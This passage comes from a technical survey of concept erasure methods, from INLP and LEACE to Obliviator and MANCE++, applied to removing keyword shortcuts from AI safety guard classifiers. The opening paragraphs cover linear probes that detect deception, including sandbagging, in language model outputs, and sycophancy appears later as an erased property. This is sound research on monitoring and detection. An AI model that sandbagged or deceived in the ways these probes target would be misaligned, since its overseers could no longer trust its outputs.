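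They first found the top 100 principal components of the training representations, the directions along which those representations varied most. They then built a small set of these components, at each step adding the one that most improved results on the new task. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. With about 15 components, average AUC on the insider trading reports rose from 0.706 to 0.929, close to the 0.936 of a probe trained directly on that task. For sandbagging, using about 14 components raised average AUC from 0.606 to 0.832.

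This search used labelled examples from the new task, so it gives an upper limit on what selection could achieve. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no such labels, in which a language model looked at the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Probes restricted to the 19 components it rated best reached 0.881 on insider trading reports (78% of the possible improvement) and 0.662 on sandbagging (25%).

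The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full representation. This fits the style and harm example, where the probe gave most weight to the coordinate that would fail elsewhere. These results come from one model and one training dataset, and they concern deception rather than harm. But Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, report a similar benefit across ten datasets from restricting probes to directions that distinguish harmful from harmless personas.

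However, choosing directions to keep is different from choosing directions to delete. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Deleting a single direction may also achieve little. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, removed each probe's direction from the representations and trained new probes, which were still highly accurate. Their harmless examples came from Alpaca, so some of the remaining signal may have been style.

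### The signal that erasure has to leave behind

Erasing keywords adds no information about harm, so it can help a probe only if a usable harm signal remains afterwards. Suppose the horizontal coordinate in the style example recorded an alarming word instead, and an eraser set it to zero for every prompt. The old probe would give harmful prompts a score of 1 and harmless ones 0. Both scores are far below its threshold of 5, so it would classify every prompt as harmless. A new probe trained on the vertical coordinate would classify every prompt correctly, but if the representation had no vertical coordinate, the new probe could do no better than chance.

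The choice of data for this retraining matters as much as the erasure. Balani and Panda found that AdvBench's requests and Alpaca's instructions also differ systematically in length, so a probe retrained on them without its keywords could still use length as a shortcut to separate them.

On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes reached an AUC of about 0.9 on groups of prompts whose alarming words they had not seen in training. This is the best sign here that some harm signal would remain after keywords are erased, although the probes could still use other words. On OR-Bench, the probes' AUC was between 0.67 and 0.84 with every word available. Erasure could raise it by removing cues that caused false alarms, or lower it by removing much of the information the probes used.

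## Linear erasure and what it leaves behind

Researchers developed most linear erasure methods on the same problem, removing a person's gender from representations of text while keeping the person's profession. Erasing keyword shortcuts from a safety classifier is a similar problem, with the alarming word in place of gender and harm in place of profession.

The standard dataset is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest.

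After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" from the text, classifiers still identified gender 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining clues included words such as "husband" and "women". If "kill" were deleted from a prompt, a classifier could probably infer it from the surrounding words in much the same way.

The study measured bias by the true positive rate (TPR) gap, the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. One classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested directly whether the classifiers ignored gendered words. They removed first names, swapped the other gendered words and left the rest of the text unchanged. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending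 on the classifier.

### From one direction to hundreds

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) introduced the simplest kind of linear erasure, for word vectors (one fixed vector per vocabulary word). The method compares pairs such as "she" and "he", finds the main direction *g* in which the pairs differ, and subtracts each neutral word's component along it. If *g* has length 1, the new vector is

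*w′* = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this subtraction hides gender more than it removes it. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort their vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the subtraction. A nonlinear classifier trained on some of the gendered words predicted the leanings of others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

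The subtraction had barely changed the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, chose the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender.
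2. Delete each representation's component along the classifier's weight vector, so that the classifier now gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the more common answer.

Thirty-five rounds of erasure on word vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Deleting ten learned directions cut it to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs cut it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

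Even when gender can't be detected across the biographies as a whole, it may still be detectable within one profession, such as nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. A keyword eraser could likewise train its classifier only on harmful prompts in some rounds and only on harmless ones in others.

### Why one direction can be enough

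A small example, adapted from *LEACE*, shows how INLP can delete more than necessary. Suppose there are equal numbers of female surgeons, male surgeons, female teachers and male teachers. The horizontal coordinate is 1 for surgeons and −1 for teachers. The vertical coordinate is the horizontal coordinate plus 1 for women or minus 1 for men.

| Biography | Original | After one INLP round | After Mean Projection | After LEACE |
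|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Male surgeon | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Female teacher | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Male teacher | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The best linear classifier for gender subtracts the horizontal coordinate from the vertical one, which gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. INLP therefore deletes the direction (−1, 1). Women then average (0.5, 0.5) and men (−0.5, −0.5), so a new classifier can still predict gender better than chance. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes all information about profession as well as gender.

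In the original data, women average (0, 1) and men (0, −1). These averages differ only vertically, so deleting the vertical coordinate makes them equal in one step and keeps the information about profession. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed this method as Mean Projection. On word vectors, one such projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as many rounds of INLP did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

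Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, reached a single direction by another route. Their method, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game between a linear classifier with weights *θ* and a projection *P* that may delete at most *k* directions:

min over *θ*, max over *P*: Σ loss(*yₙ*, *θ* · *P* *xₙ*)

Here *xₙ* is a representation and *yₙ* is its gender label. Training alternates between adjusting *θ* to lower the classifier's error and adjusting *P* to raise it. INLP instead only minimises the error, then deletes the direction the classifier used.

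On biographies represented by BERT, deleting one direction with R-LACE cut a gender classifier's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Deleting one direction with INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to match R-LACE, and accuracy at predicting profession then fell from 79.1% to 71.9%. With R-LACE, it fell only to 78.9%.

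The same experiments included adversarial training, which trains the whole network to make a gender classifier fail. The classifiers used in that training ended up with accuracy close to chance, but newly trained ones recovered gender more than 99% of the time. This is a good reason to measure leakage with a newly trained probe.

### LEACE and the smallest linear edit

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) computes the erasure with a formula instead of searching for directions. The formula relies on linear guardedness being equivalent to equal class averages.

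The first half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. For a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every text's representation with its group's average therefore never raises the loss. If the group averages are equal, this replacement makes all texts identical to the classifier, so it can do no better than a constant guess. The second half shows that if the averages differ, giving a small weight to the direction between them lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess.

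The condition can also be written as a covariance. Let *Zⱼ* be 1 for texts in class *j* and 0 for all others, and let *Xᵢ* be one coordinate of the representation. Then

Cov(*Xᵢ*, *Zⱼ*) = P(*Zⱼ* = 1) · (average of *Xᵢ* in class *j* − overall average of *Xᵢ*)

Half the people in the example are women. Their average vertical coordinate is 1 and the overall average is 0, so the covariance is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The covariance for the horizontal coordinate is zero. The classes have equal averages exactly when all these covariances, together called the cross-covariance, are zero.

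Many linear edits achieve this. LEACE picks the edit that moves the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺ *Q* *W* (*x* − *μ*)

In this formula *μ* is the average representation, *W* is a whitening matrix, *Q* keeps only the directions that are correlated with the erased property after whitening, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. For the female surgeon at (1, 2), the calculation goes like this:

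1. Subtract the overall average, which is (0, 0) here, so she stays at (1, 2).
2. Whiten the data, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The four points become the corners of a square, and she moves to (0.45, 1.34).
3. Keep only her component along the line between the whitened averages for women and men. This is (−0.45, 0.89).
4. Reverse the whitening, which turns that component into (0, 1), and subtract it from her original position. She ends at (1, 1).

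LEACE and Mean Projection both make the women indistinguishable from the men in this example, but LEACE moves the points by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for Mean Projection. Part of the vertical coordinate reflects profession. LEACE restores that part using the horizontal coordinate, while Mean Projection deletes it.

LEACE rebuilds each coordinate as closely as it can from the parts of the representation that are uncorrelated with the erased property. Among all edits that erase the property using a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, it is provably the smallest under a family of distance measures. The smallest edit may still not be the one that least damages a safety classifier, because the formula doesn't take harm into account.

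*LEACE* also derives a version for cases where the label is known when the eraser runs. This version subtracts the part of the representation that a linear regression on the label predicts, and it can make an even smaller edit. It suits keywords much better than gender, because a simple text search can detect whether a prompt contains "kill", while the system usually has to infer gender.

The table compares the methods on biographies represented by BERT. Each cell gives the values before and after erasure. The TPR gap is a root-mean-square average over professions, so 0.1 means a typical gap of about 10 percentage points.

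| Method | Directions deleted | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| INLP, R-LACE study | 100 | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| LEACE | 1 | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |

The studies prepared their data differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Results also depend on whether the classifier is refitted after erasure. When the *LEACE* researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the TPR gap went back up to 0.158.

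One likely reason is that the TPR gap compares women and men within a profession, whereas LEACE equalises only their overall averages. A refitted classifier can use whatever differences remain between female and male surgeons, or between female and male nurses. Similarly, refitting a guard's verdict layer after erasure could bring back some of its reliance on keywords.

### Erasing at every layer

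Concept scrubbing, also introduced in *LEACE*, applies an eraser at every layer to stop later layers from recovering the erased property. It fits an eraser on the first layer's representations, applies it, passes the edited representations to the next layer, and fits a new eraser on the result. It fits the erasers in sequence because each edit changes what later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model could miss part of the property.

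This would be impractical with INLP. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 directions at a single layer, compared with 17 for LEACE, and still left the parts of speech partly detectable.

*LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from language models and measured how many bits they needed to predict each byte of text, where fewer is better. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, and an older erasure method that skips whitening raised it to 3.24. The paper concludes that language models depend heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

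That conclusion is reasonable for LLaMA, but the results for the Pythia family of models look more like general damage. The two largest Pythia models needed 3.57 and 3.20 bits, while guessing tokens by their frequency needs only 2.66. Losing information about part of speech should not make a model worse than that. A single keyword is a far narrower property than part of speech, so scrubbing it may do less damage, but *LEACE* leaves testing narrow concepts to future work.

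### Same average, different spread

All these methods can leave the "far from 0" pattern that only a nonlinear probe detects. For a more realistic example of how much this pattern can reveal, suppose that after erasure one coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with variance 1 for texts without "kill" and variance 9 for texts with it.

The two distributions are equally likely where

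*e*^(−*x*²/2) = (1/3) · *e*^(−*x*²/18)

which gives *x*² = 2.25 × ln 9 / 2 ≈ 2.47, or a distance of about 1.57. If a nonlinear probe guesses "kill" whenever *x* is farther from zero than that, it is right for 88% of the texts without the word and 60% of the texts with it. With equally many of each, its accuracy is about 74%.

A neural network can do this with one nonlinear layer. A common building block, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) is the distance of *x* from zero. This distance averages about 0.80 in the first group and 2.39 in the second. Because the averages differ again, a linear probe on the layer's output can detect the word.

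Real representations contain plenty of information of this kind. In 2026, Avitan and colleagues tested erasers in 39 settings, combining 13 language models with three properties: gender in the Bias in Bios data, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the safety of a response. After each erasure, they trained a new nonlinear probe. On average, its accuracy was about 18 percentage points above that of always guessing the majority class after LEACE, and about 14 points above after INLP.

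The averages hide large differences between properties. The table shows the nonlinear probe's accuracy after LEACE and after an extra step that deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most.

| Erased property | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

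Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods. This is true of INLP, which left most models a point or less above the majority guess, and of LEACE with the extra step. LEACE alone reached the majority guess in only four of the 13 models. For sycophancy, it apparently left mostly a difference in spread, as in the example with two normal distributions. Gender and safety left more complicated traces, which take nonlinear methods to remove.

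These figures may understate what remains, because they come from a fairly small probe with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on 7,200 examples per setting. It is also hard to guess whether keywords would behave like sycophancy or like gender.

### When a linear guarantee is enough

A linear guarantee suits a guard that is a linear probe. In the INLP study, Ravfogel and colleagues set up the same arrangement in a full network. They trained the network, placed the eraser just before its last layer, and then retrained only that layer. After erasure, texts with and without "kill" have the same average harm score on data like that used to fit the eraser.

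A linear guard can flag texts with "kill" more often than other texts even if both groups have the same average harm score. If the scores followed the two normal distributions above and the guard flagged every score over 1.57, it would flag 30% of the texts with "kill" and 6% of the rest. A test of a linear guard should therefore compare false positive rates as well as average scores.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a binary verdict can leak only a limited amount about a linearly guarded binary property, but that a classifier with more than two labels can reveal it. For example, suppose a classifier chooses among three labels by picking the highest of the scores −*x*, 1.57 and *x*. Each score is linear, but the classifier picks the middle label exactly when *x* is within 1.57 of zero. Anyone who sees the labels can guess the word with the same 74% accuracy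 as the nonlinear probe. Guards that sort prompts into several categories of harm could have this problem even if the eraser is applied right before their last layer.

Linear erasure offers a much weaker guarantee when the eraser is placed at a middle layer of a fine-tuned safety classifier. On word vectors, nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender more than 90% of the time after R-LACE. Ravfogel and colleagues advise passing linearly erased representations only to linear classifiers.

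Such a guard may still respond very little to the leftover differences in spread if its later layers stay frozen. Those layers learned from representations that contained the erased word in its original form, whereas researchers train a new probe specifically to find traces of it. Further training after the erasure is riskier, because it would reward the guard for using any trace that still predicts the label.

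## Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Linear guardedness may not be enough if the guard has nonlinear layers after the eraser. Three recent methods (Obliviator, MANCE++ and a conditional autoencoder) aim to stop any classifier from detecting the erased property. They remove far more of it than LEACE does, but some also destroy a lot of other information.

### Why earlier kernel methods fell short

Researchers first tried to extend linear erasure with kernels. A kernel measures how similar two representations are, and using one has the same effect as expanding each representation into a longer list of features, including nonlinear ones such as *x*². KCE and kSAL erase linearly in this expanded space. Akbari and colleagues point out that this only stops classifiers that are linear in the same space.

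For example, suppose *x* is −1 for half of the texts with "kill" and +1 for the other half. Of the other texts, half are at 0, a quarter at −√2 and a quarter at +√2. In both groups *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages 1, so a linear classifier given these two features can't separate the groups. But a classifier that checks whether *x*² is close to 1 finds every "kill" text. Richer kernels add more features, but a new classifier can always combine the erased features in nonlinear ways.

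### A measure for any kind of dependence

LEACE makes the covariance between the representation and the label zero, which rules out only linear dependence. Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends covariance to nonlinear functions. The idea is to find a smooth function of the representation and a smooth function of the label whose outputs have the largest possible covariance, σ₁. Further pairs of functions, unrelated to the earlier ones, give σ₂, σ₃ and so on. HSIC adds up the squares:

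HSIC = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the property are statistically independent, in which case no classifier can predict the property from the representation better than chance. The Gaussian kernel, which gives two points a similarity of *e*^(−distance²/2), is one such kernel.

Nobody has to search for the functions one by one. Given *n* texts, the estimate is

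HSIC ≈ trace(*K H L H*) / *n*²

*K* contains the similarity between every pair of representations, *L* contains the similarity between every pair of labels, *H* subtracts averages, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two groups are the same size and *L* has 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for the rest, the formula equals a quarter of the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity between groups.

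Suppose two "kill" texts lie at −1 and +1 and two other texts lie at 0. With the Gaussian kernel, the average similarity is 0.784 within groups and 0.607 between them, so HSIC is (0.784 − 0.607) / 4, about 0.044. If similarity is instead the product of the two coordinates, as in ordinary covariance, both averages are 0, so HSIC is 0 and doesn't detect the dependence.

### Obliviator

Obliviator alternates between two steps:

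1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to produce a new representation with a low HSIC with the erased property and a high HSIC with the information to keep. That information includes the original representation, the encoder's own input and, if available, labels for a task such as predicting profession.
2. Find functions of the new representation that correlate strongly with the information to keep, considering only functions that have zero covariance with the erased property. The outputs of these functions become the encoder's input in the next round.

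Akbari and colleagues train in rounds because the two goals conflict, and a single round would probably produce a poor compromise. The second step makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to find.

The researchers tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. For the tweets, they erased race, inferred from dialect, and the task was to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. After each round, they trained several kinds of nonlinear probe and recorded the highest accuracy any of them reached.

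With BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 points above that of always guessing the majority class. With BERT left unchanged and no task labels, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator lowered probe accuracy to the majority-class level on all three datasets.

Erasing gender reduced profession accuracy about as much in GPT-2 as in BERT, but less in two newer models, LLaMA and DeepSeek. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, it removed the gender information from DeepSeek's representations with only a slight drop in profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models keep gender and profession better separated. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's representations are also more than five times as long as BERT's (4,096 numbers against 768), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability.

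Erasing race removed more of the sentiment information as the tweet data became more skewed. In one version of the data, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Training data in which nine in ten "kill" texts are harmful would be even more skewed.

### MANCE++

Avitan and colleagues assume that real representations occupy only a small, curved region of the space available to them. An edit that pushes a representation out of this region may damage other information, so their method tries to keep every edited representation inside it.

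MANCE++ begins with LEACE and the extra step that reduces differences in spread. It then runs up to 60 rounds of small edits:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the erased property, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest for each text. The probe is new every eight rounds, since each edit can expose traces that the old one did not use.
2. Find the text's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary. These tangent directions approximate the local shape of the region.
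3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along the tangent directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most.
4. Subtract a multiple of the representation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

Suppose a text is at (3, 1) and its neighbours vary only along the diagonal. The probe's direction is (1, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), so the edit moves the text diagonally. If the neighbours are 2 units away on average, the edit can move the text by at most 0.2, to about (2.86, 0.86). The cap matters because the tangent directions describe the region accurately only near the point where the method estimated them.

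The table compares MANCE++ with Obliviator across the same 39 settings in which Avitan and colleagues tested LEACE. For each limit on how far control accuracy may fall, it gives the average leakage in percentage points. Each average covers only the settings in which the method could stay within the limit.

| Allowed fall in control accuracy | MANCE++ leakage | Settings covered | Obliviator leakage | Settings covered |
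|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 4.3 | 39 of 39 |
| 3 points | 0.0 | 37 of 39 | 4.0 | 39 of 39 |
| 5 points | 0.0 | 38 of 39 | 4.0 | 39 of 39 |
| 10 points | 0.0 | 39 of 39 | 2.7 | 39 of 39 |

Settings where a method fails are left out of its average, so failing on the hardest ones can make the average lower. At the 1-point limit, MANCE++ is missing six of the 39 settings. If leakage in those six averaged more than about 19 points, its average over all 39 would be no better than Obliviator's. Leakage that high is possible, because LEACE alone leaves gender about 20 points above the majority guess.

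At the 3-point limit, MANCE++ is missing only two settings. Even if a probe could predict the property perfectly in both, average leakage over all 39 settings would be about 2.5 points, still below Obliviator's 4.0, so the advantage of MANCE++ is more secure at this limit.

The figures for Obliviator are less certain because another table in the same paper conflicts with the 39 settings above. It shows Obliviator within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings, with leakage of 0.0 in those 13.

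Most of the difference comes from gender. With a 5-point limit, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. This is consistent with Obliviator's own results, in which gender became undetectable, because Obliviator can achieve that when allowed to lose more profession accuracy. On the safety labels, Obliviator was within a point of the majority guess in most models.

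Avitan and colleagues credit the tangent directions for the improvement. A version without them left 6 to 10 points of leakage and often exceeded the limits. But that version also replaced the individual cap on each edit with one step size for every text, so the cap may account for part of the improvement.

In the safety setting, the experiment erased the label for whether a response is safe and used helpfulness as the control. A guard must keep the information about safety, so this setting is less relevant to guards than its name suggests.

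The helpfulness control may also have been too weak to detect damage. After MANCE++ erased the safety label, helpfulness accuracy changed by 0.0 points in ten of the 13 models. With 2,400 test examples, a net change of two correct answers would round to 0.1 points. This could be because the probe gave the more common answer to nearly every example, both before and after the erasure.

MANCE++ is also slow. In one setting, it took about eight minutes to fit and apply, compared with 24 seconds for Obliviator and 4 seconds for LEACE. Editing a new text requires searching stored representations for its neighbours, which would delay every message a guard screens.

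### Reconstruction plus independence

The third method, from Simai and colleagues, is a conditional autoencoder, which consists of two small neural networks. The encoder turns a representation *x* into an erased version *z*. The decoder receives *z* together with the true value *c* of the erased property, such as whether the text contains "kill", and tries to rebuild *x*. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(*z*, *c*)

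where λ controls the strength of the erasure.

The second term pushes information about the word out of *z*. The first term keeps everything else in *z*, because the decoder is given the word and has to recover the rest from *z*. An encoder that gave every text the same *z* would make *z* perfectly independent of the word but reconstruct the text very poorly. An encoder that copied *x* into *z* would allow perfect reconstruction but leave the information about the word in place.

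The proof that the two conditions are sufficient uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If *z* is independent of *c*, then the information that *z* carries about *x* is

I(*X*; *Z*) = H(*X* | *C*) − H(*X* | *Z*, *C*)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the representation *x* that remains once the word is known. It depends only on the data, so the encoder can't change it. The second is the uncertainty that remains once *z* is also known. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, and *z* then holds as much information about *x* as any representation independent of the word can.

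If the four kinds of text from the first example of erasure (harmful or harmless, with or without "kill") are equally common, then knowing whether a text contains the word leaves one bit of uncertainty, which is whether the text is harmful. If *z* records only whether the text is harmful, it carries that bit and no information about the word, and it satisfies both conditions.

Simai and colleagues assume that the erased property is independent of everything else in the representation. In the example, texts containing "kill" would have to be no more likely to be harmful than other texts, which is rarely true of a guard's data.

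A subtler problem is that the theorem guarantees harm can be recovered from *z* and the word together, but a guard would receive only *z*. Suppose half of the texts are harmful, and the encoder outputs the correct harm label for texts without "kill" and the opposite label for texts with it. This *z* is independent of the word. The decoder can undo the flip because it also receives the word, but a guard that receives only *z* gets no information about harm.

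For a related result about changing a property's value, Simai and colleagues add an assumption that rules out such flips. The assumption holds if no two values of the remaining information are equally likely. If 60% of texts were harmful, the flipped label would be "harmful" for 60% of the texts without "kill" and 40% of those with it, so it would no longer be independent of the word.

In practice, the trained encoders do not seem to have this problem, since profession accuracy measured from *z* alone stayed high. The table compares the autoencoder with Obliviator at similar gender accuracy, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7%. The ranges cover Obliviator with and without profession labels, which the autoencoder never used.

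| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, profession accuracy was about 81% for BERT and 85% for DeepSeek, so the autoencoder lowered it by about 7 and 9 points. The LLaMA result looks best partly because the erasure was less complete. On one tweet task, the autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels, and on the other it beat that version at low leakage. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for every method, so typical results are probably somewhat worse.

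They attribute the improvement to using reconstruction instead of HSIC to preserve information. Multiplying every representation by 0.001 loses no information, yet it reduces HSIC almost to zero. A method that maximises HSIC can therefore favour representations that suit the kernel over those that contain the most information. Obliviator rescales its representations, which reduces this problem but does not remove it in general.

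Simai and colleagues did not include MANCE++ in their comparison, and Avitan and colleagues did not include the autoencoder, so it is unclear which method works better.

Using the autoencoder in the middle of a guard would be harder than these results suggest. In the main experiments *z* has 512 numbers, but the guard's next layer needs a vector of the original length. The decoder can produce one if it receives the same value of *c* for every text, such as "no 'kill'".

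Simai and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen2.5-7B, decoding every prompt as non-toxic. New probes still identified toxicity 77.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% before the change and 50% for guessing. The prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time, so some of the remaining signal probably came from topic.

Substituting the decoded vectors while the model was generating text made its output unusable. Decoding with the original label did similar damage, so the cause was imperfect reconstruction. These errors would have less opportunity to build up in a guard that outputs a single verdict, but nobody seems to have tested this.

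### Matching whole distributions

Another approach, density matching, tries to give both groups the same distribution of representations, not only the same average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced a version called LEOPARD, which deletes directions until the two distributions look alike and works best when applied after LEACE. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from guessing, but also reduced accuracy at predicting profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. A linear edit can defeat some nonlinear probes, but here it had to delete four-fifths of the dimensions.

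*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) instead reshaped each group's representations step by step into the same bell-shaped distribution. Afterward, gender could be predicted only about as accurately as by always guessing the majority gender, while profession accuracy was 70.2%. MUtE uses a classifier to decide which group a text belongs to, so misclassified texts are reshaped incorrectly. A keyword eraser could avoid these mistakes by searching the text for the keyword.

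Saillenfest also tested MUtE on online comments from Jigsaw, a dataset for detecting toxicity, but erased religion from them. The test used GPT-4 embeddings of about 87,000 training comments and 9,000 test comments, with five religion labels. A graph of the results shows probe accuracy falling to about the level of always guessing the most common label. It also shows how much information survived the erasure, measured by how well a network could rebuild the original embeddings. The main accuracy tables cover only the biographies and tweets.

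Mentions of a religion can act as lexical shortcuts in a toxicity classifier. Measuring toxicity accuracy on these comments would have come close to the test needed for guards, which is whether the classifier still works without those shortcuts.

### What failed probes and listed controls can miss

Simai and colleagues chose a neural network with five hidden layers as the probe for their main results because it was the strongest in their search. On one set of tweets, however, simpler methods predicted race more accurately after erasure. A slightly smaller network was correct 52.9% of the time, while a method that copies the labels of the nearest neighbours was correct 57.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would be correct 50.1% of the time.

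They also tested for independence without training a probe. They computed HSIC between the erased representations and the race labels in a sample of new tweets, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values would occur by chance. Across 20 such samples, a 5% threshold would give about one false alarm if the data were independent.

The test found no dependence in any of the 20 samples from either dataset when each sample had 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 tweets per sample it found dependence in 13 samples from one dataset and 10 from the other. The remaining dependence is real but weak, since HSIC had fallen at least 67-fold. Some guards train on millions of examples, so further training after the erasure could give them enough data to exploit it.

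Control accuracy depends heavily on which controls researchers choose, as Avitan and colleagues found with photographs of celebrities. For each of 40 attributes, they ran the erasure once with the five least correlated attributes as controls and once with the five most correlated. MANCE++ could stay within a 1-point limit for 39 of the 40 attributes with the least correlated controls, but for only 19 with the most correlated.

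How well the attribute "male" could be erased depended heavily on the choice of controls. With controls such as narrow eyes and blurriness, MANCE++ removed it completely within the 1-point limit. With controls such as lipstick and heavy make-up, a probe could still predict it 37 points more accurately than the majority guess, even when control accuracy was allowed to fall by 5 points. A keyword eraser could likewise look harmless in a test that used prompt length or language as the control, and still destroy much of a guard's ability to recognise harm.

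## When the word cue and the meaning overlap

A keyword and harm can overlap in two ways. In the data, prompts containing the keyword may be harmful more often than other prompts. In the network, the directions that represent the keyword and harm may point partly the same way. Rebalancing the data removes the first kind of overlap but not necessarily the second.

### What it costs to ignore a useful word

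Suppose half of all prompts contain a keyword, and 80% of those are harmful, compared with 20% of the rest. If a guard's verdict is independent of the keyword, the guard has to flag the same share of prompts in both groups. Such a guard is right at most 70% of the time, even if it can recognise harm perfectly.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 prompts with the keyword are harmful, and 20 of 100 prompts without it are harmful. If the guard flags 50 in each group, it misses at least 30 harmful prompts in the first and flags at least 30 harmless ones in the second, for a total of at least 60 mistakes. Raising or lowering the share flagged equally in both groups can change the mix of mistakes but can't bring the total below 60.

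| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the best 20% of each group | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| Flags the best 50% of each group | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Flags the best 80% of each group | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Flags every prompt with the keyword and no others | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The crude keyword rule in the last row beats a perfect judge of harm that has to ignore the keyword.

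The loss is easier to overlook when the keyword is rare. If only 2% of prompts contain it and the other rates stay the same, the guard can flag 20% of each group and still be 98.8% accurate, even though it misses three quarters of the harmful prompts that contain the keyword.

Nonlinear guardedness imposes this limit because if a representation is independent of the word, so is any verdict computed from it. With only linear guardedness, a guard can still flag one group more often than the other, so the limit doesn't apply.

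A less demanding goal is for the verdict to be independent of the keyword among harmful prompts, and separately among harmless ones. This requires no loss of accuracy, since a perfect guard meets the condition by flagging every harmful prompt and no harmless prompt, whatever words they contain. An imperfect guard meets it if it misses the same share of harmful prompts with and without the word, and wrongly flags the same share of harmless prompts with and without it. This goal is much closer to what people want from a guard that doesn't overreact to "kill".

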